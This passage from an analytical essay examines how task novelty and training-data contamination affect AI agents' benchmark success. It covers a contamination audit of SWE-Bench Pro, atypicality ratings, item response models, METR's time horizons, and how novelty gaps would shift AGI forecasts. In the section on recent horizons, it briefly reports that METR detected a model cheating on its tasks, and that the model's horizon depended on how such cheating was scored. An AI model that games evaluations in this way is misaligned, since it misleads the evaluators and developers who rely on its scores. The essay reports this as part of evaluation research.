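The training data of most leading models is secret, so outsiders can only search public sources that developers might have used. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on the Hugging Face forum, searched such sources for the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

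| What the audit found | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Gold patch in the project's main branch | about 75.4% |
| Gold patch text in another public repository | 234 (32%) |
| Hidden test code visible in the original pull request | 148 (20%) |
| Content that matches the audit tool's own index | 12 (2%) |

The audit also looked for the projects in The Stack v2, a large corpus of public code. It used a Bloom filter, a compact index that can report false matches. The audit reports matches for 76 "source repositories", but these can't all be different, because the public tasks come from only 11 repositories.

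These figures measure only whether a copy is available, which is one of the conditions for memorization. The copy must also have existed before the model's training cutoff, the developer must have included it in the training data, and the model must have retained it. *AgentSeal* couldn't date the 234 outside copies. Some may be in ordinary mirrors of the projects, and others in repositories that people built from the benchmark after its release. *AgentSeal* therefore warns against treating 32% as a contamination rate.

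No model in OpenAI's recall probe reproduced a complete SWE-Bench Pro patch word for word, which suggests that a patch can be available without a model having memorized it. A model may still remember part of one.

The audit tested no models, but its results could help measure the effect of exposure. An evaluator could compare pass rates on the 234 tasks that have outside copies with those on the other 497. The two groups would need similar projects and patch sizes, because popular code may have both more copies and better documentation.

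### How predictable a model finds the text

An evaluator who can see a model's probabilities doesn't need to search a corpus. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, so the evaluator can measure how much a text surprises it on average:

average surprise = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their surprises are 1, 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the average is 1.5 bits. Text that a model has seen many times tends to have a low average.

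Routine text is also easy to predict, even if the model never saw it in training. Code that opens a file and reads its lines, for example, is predictable even in a private repository. A public bug report full of unusual product names, however, may be hard to predict even if the model saw it in training. This may be why predictability only partly indicated how much De Koning and colleagues' disguise lowered success.

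The evaluator could correct for routine text by using a second model whose training data didn't include the task. If both models assigned the text high probability, ordinary phrasing would be the likely reason. If only the first did, it would be more likely that the first model had been trained on the task. But the second model would need to be about equally capable, and the evaluator would have to know what it was trained on. Many developers of closed models also don't reveal the probabilities that this method requires.

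### Distance from known tasks

Embeddings avoid the problem of exact wording. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. If we treat the lists as arrows, a common measure of the distance between two texts is

cosine distance = 1 − cos(angle between the arrows)

The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A task's novelty score could be its distance from the nearest known task. The two descriptions of the Django bug would probably be close together, even though they share no 3-grams.

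Tasks with similar descriptions can need different solutions. The billing bug may be closer to other reports about invoices than to the Django bug, even though the Django fix would solve it. If two requests differ only in whether to charge tax before or after a discount, their embeddings could be almost identical, but the agent has to write different code for each.

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) checked embedding distances and model ratings against human judgement, using solutions that agents produced in ten machine-learning competitions. Three trained annotators rated 300 attempts from 0 (routine, such as changing one training setting) to 4 (transformational), by how much each differed from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run.

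The researchers then compared these ratings with automatic scores, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-5, which used the same rating scale as the annotators, reached 0.73. The embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt reached 0.64, and the average distance to all earlier attempts reached 0.50. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, reached 0.54, so a model's rating isn't always better than an embedding distance.

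For tasks too, the nearest example is probably a better guide than the average. If a model has already seen an almost identical bug, it doesn't matter that thousands of other bugs were different. Evaluators could also borrow a two-step method from the same study. To compare an agent's solution with up to 3,747 human ones, Bhushan and colleagues used embeddings to find the closest, then asked GPT-5 how different the approach was. They had a model summarise all the code first, so that coding style would count for less. An evaluator could similarly find the public issues closest to a bug and ask whether knowing their fixes would be enough to solve it.

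However, the 0.73 correlation doesn't measure how well a model would rate the novelty of tasks. The annotators and GPT-5 could see all the earlier attempts they were asked to compare, but someone rating a task's novelty usually can't see the training data and has to guess what it contained. The study also looked at new solutions rather than new tasks.

### The atypicality scale

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make this kind of guess for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, a set they call ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). GPT-4o rated every question from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and volume (how long a competent person would need). A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong.

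One of the 18 scales is atypicality, which measures how uncommon a task is and how unlikely it is to have appeared in existing sources. The supplement to Zhou and colleagues' 2026 version in *Nature* defines the scale's levels.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Exactly the same instance of the task appears many times on the Internet" | Name the capital of France |
| 1 | The task is "very common" and the instance probably appears often | Find the derivative of sin(x) |
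| 2 | The task is "moderately common" but the instance differs somewhat from common examples | Add 21251 and 2835 |
| 3 | The task is "somewhat common but the specific task instance is quite rare" | Add a 16-digit and a 17-digit number |
| 4 | The instance is "infrequent or presented in notably different ways from standard formulations" | Work out which of five characters are lying |
| 5+ | The task is "fundamentally different" from those in public sources, or the instance has no close parallel there | Design 20 Formula 1 circuits shaped like constellations |

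The scale combines kinds of novelty that may affect agents differently. Adding two very long numbers is a new instance of a familiar task, while designing constellation racetracks is closer to a new kind of task. Unusual wording also counts as novelty. One level 4 example is a convoluted version of a simple question about which part of the brain is active when people learn new words. A model that can answer the simple version may only need to decode the wording.

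Some of the examples also get harder as they become less typical. Adding 16-digit numbers takes more steps than adding 2 and 2, so there are more chances to make a mistake. If a model fails only on the long numbers, we can't tell from the atypicality rating whether it failed because they are rare or because they are long.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues compared them with those of five people. They used an agreement index that equals 1 when raters choose the same level and 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random ones. For atypicality, the five people's ratings scored 0.80 against each other. The consensus they reached after discussion scored 0.83 against GPT-4o on 50 questions. Researchers usually treat 0.7 as good agreement. But by the usual formula, two ratings one level apart on this scale score 0.83, so GPT-4o may typically have been about one level off.

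Some ratings were further off. For a question about where the film director Lotte Reiniger lived from 1980 to 1981, the people rated atypicality 3 and GPT-4o rated it 5. Under the instructions, any task found in a standard benchmark should also be rated below 5. GPT-4o rated 60 questions 5, although every question in ADeLe came from a benchmark.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the scale measures what a model has seen. The people and GPT-4o judged how common a question seemed, without access to the tested models' training data. They also gave each question a single rating, although its novelty differs between models. Researchers could test the scale by rating questions for an OLMo model and counting how often those questions occur in its training data.

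### Reading an ability from a curve

Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to estimate a model's ability on each scale. For atypicality, they group questions by level, leaving out any question that has a higher rating on another scale. They then calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling curve of this form:

success rate at level d = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (d − a)))

Here, a is the level at which the model answers half the questions correctly, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. If a is 4 and k is 1.1, the model answers about 90% of questions correctly at level 2, 75% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 25% at level 5. The researchers define ability as the area under the curve, which is usually close to a.

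An ability estimate depends less on the mix of questions than an overall score does. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the questions on that curve correctly. If someone repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

A falling atypicality curve doesn't prove that novelty causes failure, though, because questions at higher levels can also require more reasoning and knowledge. At level 2, the other demands can be no higher than 2, but at level 4 they can be as high as 4. The curve could therefore fall even if models failed only because of the harder reasoning.

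### Predicting success without atypicality

To test how useful the ratings are, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor used the ratings to estimate how likely its model was to answer a question correctly. A common measure of such a predictor is AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it answered incorrectly. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

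The table shows results averaged across models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The first row comes from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 paper, and the other two come from the supplement.

| Information used | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 ratings and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Everything except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
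| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Atypicality, volume and unguessability predict success fairly well on their own. But leaving them out lowers the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the other ratings already contain most of the same information. Atypicality correlates strongly with several of those ratings. A predictor given a rating of how much advanced reasoning a question needs can therefore do almost as well without a rating of how unusual the question is.

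The researchers removed all three measures together, so these results don't show how much atypicality contributes on its own, which may be even less. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled one measure at a time to see how much the predictions worsened, unguessability ranked second of the 19 measures and atypicality tenth. That ranking isn't conclusive either, because shuffling atypicality would barely affect the predictions if other measures contained the same information.

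A direct test would add atypicality to a difficulty rating. In the supplement, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and this rating alone reached an AUROC of 0.73 on new questions from known tasks. Combining it with two other ways of classifying tasks raised the AUROC to 0.76 and 0.77, but the researchers didn't combine it with atypicality alone.

Individual benchmarks show the correlation between novelty and difficulty. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is rated low for both atypicality and reasoning, while the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad are rated high for both. A model that solves GSM8K but fails the Olympiad problems may be struggling with novelty, difficulty or both.

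ADeLe's questions are also a poor sample of agents' work. They include law-school admission questions, chemistry problems and Olympiad maths, all in text. The models didn't have to search a repository or recover from a failed command. Much of the novelty of a bug in private code is in files not mentioned in the task description, so a rater who sees only the description would miss it.

### Predicting which coding tasks agents fail

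Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, made similar predictions for coding agents. They used published results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work and a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster. Their method builds on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. They divide an agent's ability between its model and its scaffold:

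chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)))

If the model's ability is 1.0, the scaffold's is 0.5 and the task's difficulty is 1.5, the agent has a 50% chance of success. On a task with a difficulty of 2.5, its chance is 27%.

The researchers first estimated each task's difficulty from which agents had solved it, then trained a model to predict that difficulty from the task itself. The model's inputs were embeddings of the issue, the gold patch, the tests and the repository, and a language model's ratings of 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. On tasks not used in training, embeddings alone and ratings alone each predicted success better than the agent's average pass rate did, and using both was slightly better.

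That baseline is easy to beat because it predicts the same chance of success for an agent on every task. The method is still useful to benchmark designers, who can estimate how hard a task is before paying to run agents on it. A company with an unsolved bug would lack some of the information the method uses, because it has no gold patch yet.

The method doesn't separate difficulty from novelty either. Ge and colleagues infer difficulty from agents' failures, so a task that is new to every agent will look hard even if an engineer would find it easy. The method also gives each task only one difficulty value, so it can't represent the advantage that a model trained on a particular bug has over one that wasn't.

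An evaluator could account for novelty by subtracting c × novelty inside the formula. Novelty would be 1 if the task appeared after the model's release and 0 if it appeared before training ended. If an agent would otherwise have a 50% chance of success and c is 0.5, its chance on a new task would be 38%. The evaluator could estimate c by comparing models with different training cutoffs. Dates would show only whether the specific task instance is new, but the formula could use any novelty score that varies between models.

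### Comparing tasks of equal difficulty

None of these studies has convincingly shown that a novelty score predicts failure when difficulty stays the same. A comparison in Zhou and colleagues' supplement perhaps comes closest. It uses OMEGA, a collection of maths problems. One part of OMEGA contains both problems similar to those used in training and problems that go beyond them, and models do worse on the second group. The researchers found that the two groups had almost the same ratings except for atypicality, and concluded that atypicality explains the drop.

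That conclusion depends on ratings that may be off by a level, so a modest difference in difficulty could go unnoticed. There is good reason to expect such a difference, because OMEGA designed the unfamiliar problems in this part to be more complex versions of the familiar ones.

A better test would use working times from people who know the kind of work but haven't seen the tasks. An evaluator would score every task for novelty before running any agents, then compare agents' success rates on tasks that take people about the same time. If agents solved 70% of the familiar one-hour tasks and 55% of the unfamiliar ones, the novelty score would help predict failures that working time alone didn't. METR has timed people on many of its agent tasks and has also rated tasks for novelty, so its data suit this comparison better than ADeLe's questions do.

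## Novelty in METR's time horizon and in forecasts built on it

METR measures each task by how long people take to do it. It gives skilled professionals the same instructions and tools as the agents, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks. They range from short ones, such as picking out a shell script by its file name (3 seconds), to long ones, such as speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). A later version of the suite has 228 tasks.

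METR runs an agent several times on every task and fits a falling curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that agents reach 80% success only on tasks 4 to 6 times shorter than h. If the factor is 5, β is about 0.86, and an agent with a two-hour horizon solves 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

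Human time is the only property of a task in the formula. If agents do worse on novel tasks than on familiar ones of the same length, the novel tasks fall below the curve, and a separate curve for them would have a shorter horizon. Let k be the number of times shorter. If both curves have the same slope,

k = (odds of success on familiar tasks / odds of success on novel tasks)^(1/β)

In the first section's worked example, an agent solved 80% of familiar tasks and 40% of equally difficult novel ones. The odds are 4 and 2/3, a ratio of 6, so k is 6^(1/0.86), or about 8. An agent with a 16-hour horizon on familiar work would have a 2-hour horizon on novel work.

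Task length leaves a lot of variation in AI agents' success unexplained, and novelty might explain some of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined the chance of success, most of these tasks would have had mixed results. Different models also tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks, so something those tasks have in common must be involved.

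### The latest horizons

In Kwa and colleagues' data, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. By 2026, the test could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Time horizon estimates also depend on how METR scores cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

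METR added much longer tasks for its next update, on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

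### Messier tasks

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested whether their tasks were too tidy. Two contractors and a researcher checked each of the longer tasks for 16 "messiness" properties, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or no way to check an answer. A task's messiness score was the number of these properties it had. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

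Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Near the middle of the curve relating success rate to task length, making a task about one and a half times as long has the same effect.

One of the 16 properties is a "novel situation", but it has little to do with training data. A task has this property if an unusual constraint makes it significantly harder or less routine, so an unfamiliar repository wouldn't count on its own. The definition also includes difficulty, which a measure of novelty should leave out. Kwa and colleagues analysed the total score, so their result doesn't show how much this one property contributed. They acknowledge that they chose the properties partly because they expected agents to struggle with them, which probably exaggerates the effect.

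Messiness didn't clearly slow improvement. On tasks that take people under an hour, agents' success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier group. This is some of the best evidence that agents can improve equally fast on messy and tidy work, but it comes from short software tasks with automatic scoring, and the data end before most of the improvement in horizons described above.

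### Whose time counts

Kwa and colleagues also tested models on a small set of real changes to METR's private code, which the models couldn't have seen in training. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. The agents did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. One change, writing simple comments in ten files, took the maintainers under five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and the models failed all 30 attempts at it.

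A horizon measured against outsiders already allows for some unfamiliarity, because the code is new to both them and the agent. A company that compares an agent with its own staff should expect a much shorter horizon. If its staff are 10 times as fast as outsiders, an agent with a 40-hour horizon measured against outsiders can complete about half of the tasks that take the staff four hours.

People and agents can still find different things unfamiliar. The contractors often didn't know the tools in METR's code, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context. In another test, the researchers gave files and folders random or meaningless names in a task about finding a fact in a set of documents. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, so an evaluator who relied on human time would have expected the agent to do worse, but OpenAI's o1 improved from 34% to 50%.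 The original prompt mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those words, found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and guessed. The new prompt left the name out, so o1 searched more widely.

### Rating the tasks for novelty

In 2026, a researcher used METR's data to look for properties that make some tasks easier for agents than their length predicts. The researcher gave GPT-5.4 access to each task's environment and the tools an agent would have, and asked it to rate the task on about 25 factors, nearly all yes-or-no questions.

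Several factors concerned novelty, including whether leading models had probably trained on that class of task (standard coding or debugging, for example), whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and whether ideas already on the internet or in the provided documents would be enough. Others concerned feedback, such as whether the agent could easily check its score and improve it in small steps.

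For each task, the researcher calculated each model's actual success rate minus the rate METR's curve predicted, then averaged this difference over four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). If a model passed a task 30% of the time and the curve predicted 50%, the difference was −20 points. If novelty causes failure, tasks that GPT-5.4 rated as novel should have lower averages.

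The study found almost no such pattern. Before running the full analysis, the researcher had named the three most promising factors. One covered tasks that were easy to check and needed no new ideas. Another covered tasks that an agent could solve by making small improvements with known methods, and tasks too routine to need such improvements. All three factors had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the wrong direction. Among the other factors, only the use of known approaches had a significant effect in the expected direction. This effect was barely significant on one of three measures, which is weak evidence after so many comparisons.

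### Why the study may have found nothing

The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than at others, and suspects that closeness to training data is one of the main reasons. The most convincing explanation for the null result is that METR's tasks are too similar to one another. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and nearly all have automatic scoring. Most are probably close to what developers train on, which leaves few novel tasks for comparison.

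Suppose there are 150 tasks whose differences from the curve have a standard deviation of 30 points. If half are novel, the gap between the two groups has a standard error of about 5 points, so a true gap of 10 points would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance. If only 15 are novel, the standard error is about 8 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Many of METR's tasks are also variants of one another, which makes the uncertainty larger.

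Rating errors would hide the effect further. GPT-5.4 had no access to the models' training data, a limitation that also applies to ADeLe's atypicality scale, and it had no reference solutions to show how much new thinking a task required. The researcher checked some of the ratings and found them reasonable, but thought several of the definitions were vague. If a third of the tasks rated novel were actually familiar, a true gap of 15 points would appear as about 10.

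The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable human measurement for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. If METR's figure for a task is half the true time, the curve overestimates the agent's chance of success by up to 15 percentage points, which is as large as many of the effects the study was looking for. METR also scores a run as zero if the agent cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly.

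Human completion times can also reflect part of the effect of novelty. A task that needs an original idea usually takes people longer, which lowers the success rate predicted for agents. The study could therefore detect only the extra difficulty that novelty causes agents compared with people. That comparison is right for tasks in an unfamiliar repository, but it would miss much of the effect on tasks that need an idea new to everyone.

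The null result is therefore weak evidence against a small or moderate novelty gap, but better evidence against a very large one within METR's suite. Even with 15 novel tasks, a 40-point gap would be about five standard errors, and GPT-5.4 would have had to mislabel many tasks for the gap to go undetected. The result provides little evidence about work outside the suite, such as choosing a research question.

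### Easy checking and few new ideas

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that agents are strongest on software tasks that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. The 2026 study included this combination among its factors and found no clear effect. But most of METR's tasks are software tasks that are easy to check, so the suite can't show how agents do on tasks without those two properties.

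METR's November update included some tasks that lack them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results fit Greenblatt's view but don't isolate the effect of novelty. Designing an evaluation may require new ideas, but it also requires understanding what METR's researchers want, and the agent can't test whether it has succeeded. Scoring an argument requires judgement rather than invention. Models are trained on a great deal of philosophy, so the subject is hardly new to them.

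Agents do better on MirrorCode, a coding benchmark from Epoch AI, than on METR's main suite. METR has suggested that this may be because MirrorCode's tasks come with a precise specification that the agent can check its work against, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

These explanations are hard to separate because the tasks that a computer can check are also the easiest for developers to train agents on. But some tasks have only one of these advantages. A computer can check a proof of an open problem, even though no model has trained on the answer. Summarizing a meeting is familiar work but has no exact test. An evaluator could estimate how much each property matters by comparing many tasks of both kinds, matched by how long they take humans.

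### How the fitted curve affects the estimates

METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve fitted to results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for agents. Outside that range, difficulty rose more or less as METR assumes.

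An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Likewise, if an agent has a 30-minute horizon on familiar tasks and a 3-minute horizon on novel ones, k is 10 but the difference in difficulty may be slight.

For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so this correction barely changes the recent horizons in their data. But it is a reason for caution about longer tasks, because METR's older suite stopped at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty might rise more slowly or more quickly beyond that.

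Other choices also change a model's horizon more than they change the trend. METR (2026) estimated that capping task length at 8 hours lowers 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

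### From a shorter horizon to a later date

Suppose an agent's horizon on familiar work is h today and doubles every D months. After m months it is h × 2^(m/D), so it reaches a target length T after D × log₂(T/h) months. If the horizon on novel work is k times shorter but grows equally fast, it starts from h/k and reaches the same target after D × log₂(kT/h) months. The difference is

delay = D × log₂(k)

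The target cancels out, so the delay is the same for a week-long task as for a year-long one. If k is 10, the delay for novel work is about 13 months when D is 4 months and about 23 months when D is 7. If k is 8, as in the first section's example, the delay is three doublings, or 12 and 21 months for the same two values of D.

A large constant error in the horizon therefore need not change a forecast much. The factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's analysis shifts the forecast date by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. Kwa and colleagues make the same point with o1's horizon of 39 minutes. At the growth rate they assumed, the horizon would reach a month of work in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years to that, but doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

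If the two horizons grow at different speeds, k isn't constant. Suppose the horizon on familiar work doubles every 4 months and the one on novel work doubles every 7. In 28 months, the first doubles seven times and grows 128-fold, while the second doubles four times and grows 16-fold. The ratio between them grows eightfold in that time and continues to grow afterward.

The table assumes a 40-hour horizon on familiar work, which is close to what The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra. A working month is 167 hours, and a working year is 2,000.

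| Kind of work | Horizon today | Doubling time | Months until a one-month horizon | Months until a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40 hours | 4 months | 8 | 23 |
| Novel, shorter horizon | 4 hours | 4 months | 22 | 36 |
| Novel, slower growth | 40 hours | 7 months | 14 | 40 |
| Novel, shorter horizon and slower growth | 4 hours | 7 months | 38 | 63 |

Starting ten times lower delays the one-month target more than slower growth does, but the reverse is true for the one-year target. With these numbers, the two cause equal delay when the target is about four and a half doublings away. A constant gap therefore matters most in forecasts about the coming year, and growth rates become more important as forecasts look further ahead.

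### Whether novel work is improving more slowly

Nobody has measured growth separately for tasks that are novel to the models. The 4-month and 7-month doubling times in the example are close to the recent and historical rates for METR's whole suite. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If developers sped up growth mainly by training agents on tasks that a computer can check, agents may still be improving at other work at roughly the old rate.

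Time horizons grow at different rates on different sets of tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for SWE-bench Verified and found that they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suggest that human raters underestimated the time needed for the easiest bugs, which would make the older models' horizons too short and the growth too fast. Newer models also seem to remember more of the benchmark, which could contribute to the difference. A forecaster who extrapolated from SWE-bench Verified alone would have expected agents to improve about twice as fast as one who used Kwa and colleagues' tasks.

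On the other hand, AI agents improved about as quickly on the messier tasks in METR's suite as on the tidier ones. METR has also found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other fields, from very different starting points. These results are better evidence for a constant gap than for a widening one. But they cover only work that METR could score, and the messiness results stop in May 2025.

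METR's new judgement tasks can't yet settle this. If staff find none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, the success rate is zero, and a single result of zero doesn't show how quickly that rate will rise. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, started close to zero and rose sharply within months.

### What forecasters make of it

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

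Replacing the best researchers would require agents to do novel work, so a gap like those in the table could move the date to 2028 or later. But the update relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, and that research includes whatever new problems the company's researchers face. METR had published such an assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, five days before the update (METR, 2026). Newsroom America describes the assessment's finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Outsiders can't properly check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

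Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show that agents can do the novel part of research. Suppose agents do a share f of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Agents could double the pace by doing half the work, and that half could be all familiar coding and routine experiments. A tenfold speed-up would require them to do 90% of the work, which would be much harder without doing novel work.

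Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) gives a good reason not to automatically make large allowances for novelty. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that both the public and professional forecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

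Developers can train agents for a benchmark, so scores can beat a forecast without agents having improved as much on novel work. Todd's comparison also included company revenue, which is harder to dismiss. Forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that in July. Customers evidently found the agents more useful than forecasters had expected, though they may be paying mostly for help with familiar tasks.

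Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt. METR's November results support the claim that a gap exists, as does a test on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

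There is less evidence that the gap is growing, though a growing gap would push back the dates in long-range forecasts the most. Todd's record and the messiness results are reasons to be cautious about assuming it. At the current pace, a constant tenfold gap would put novel work only about a year behind. That wouldn't justify dismissing the AI Futures Project's forecast, though it would make 2027 look early.

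METR could test whether the gap between familiar and novel tasks is growing by rating its tasks for novelty in advance and publishing a separate horizon for each kind with every new model. If the familiar horizon doubles every 4 months and the novel one every 7, the ratio between them will grow about 2.4-fold in a year and sixfold in two. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans would affect every model about equally, so a change of that size should be visible even if neither horizon is exactly right. METR would need many more novel tasks than its older suite seems to contain, and it would have to keep them out of developers' training data for those two years.

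## How much of real work is new

The delays in the previous section apply to work that is entirely novel, but most jobs mix novel and familiar tasks. A forecaster also needs to know the share of the job that is novel, which is w_job in the first section's formula. If agents' success rate is 40 percentage points lower on novel tasks, a forecaster who puts the share at 20% when it is 40% will overestimate their success rate on the job by 8 points.

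### Matching benchmarks to occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. It covers all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation, and uses the database to build two classifications of work. The first goes from 23 broad job families, such as business and finance, to occupations, such as accountant, and then to tasks, such as preparing journal entries. The second sorts work by skill and ends in 41 detailed activities, such as getting information.

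The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. The researchers sampled the larger benchmarks in small batches, stopping when new batches added little variety, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 used each task's instructions to classify it by job family and by skill, choosing every branch that applied. It was able to classify 91.2% of the tasks by job family and 95.5% by skill. In a manual check of 90 tasks, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

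The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment, and within it mostly on programming. Other fields that also consist largely of computer work have very few benchmark tasks.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

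Benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues report that these account for less than 5% of employment, although the figures they give for each, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%.

Both totals look small because employment is spread over all 41 skills. The researchers multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by how important O*NET rates each skill there. An even split would give each skill 2.4%, so these two are about as important as the average one. The 2.4% therefore doesn't mean that only one worker in forty uses a computer. But benchmarks test these two skills far more than the others, and hardly test skills that involve dealing with other people.

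### Work that benchmarks leave out

The study covered what benchmarks test, not what models have trained on, so these gaps don't show which work is new to agents. Very few benchmark tasks concern law, for example, but leading models have probably trained on a great many published judgments and statutes. Summarising a standard lease could be familiar work for a model even if no agent benchmark includes it.

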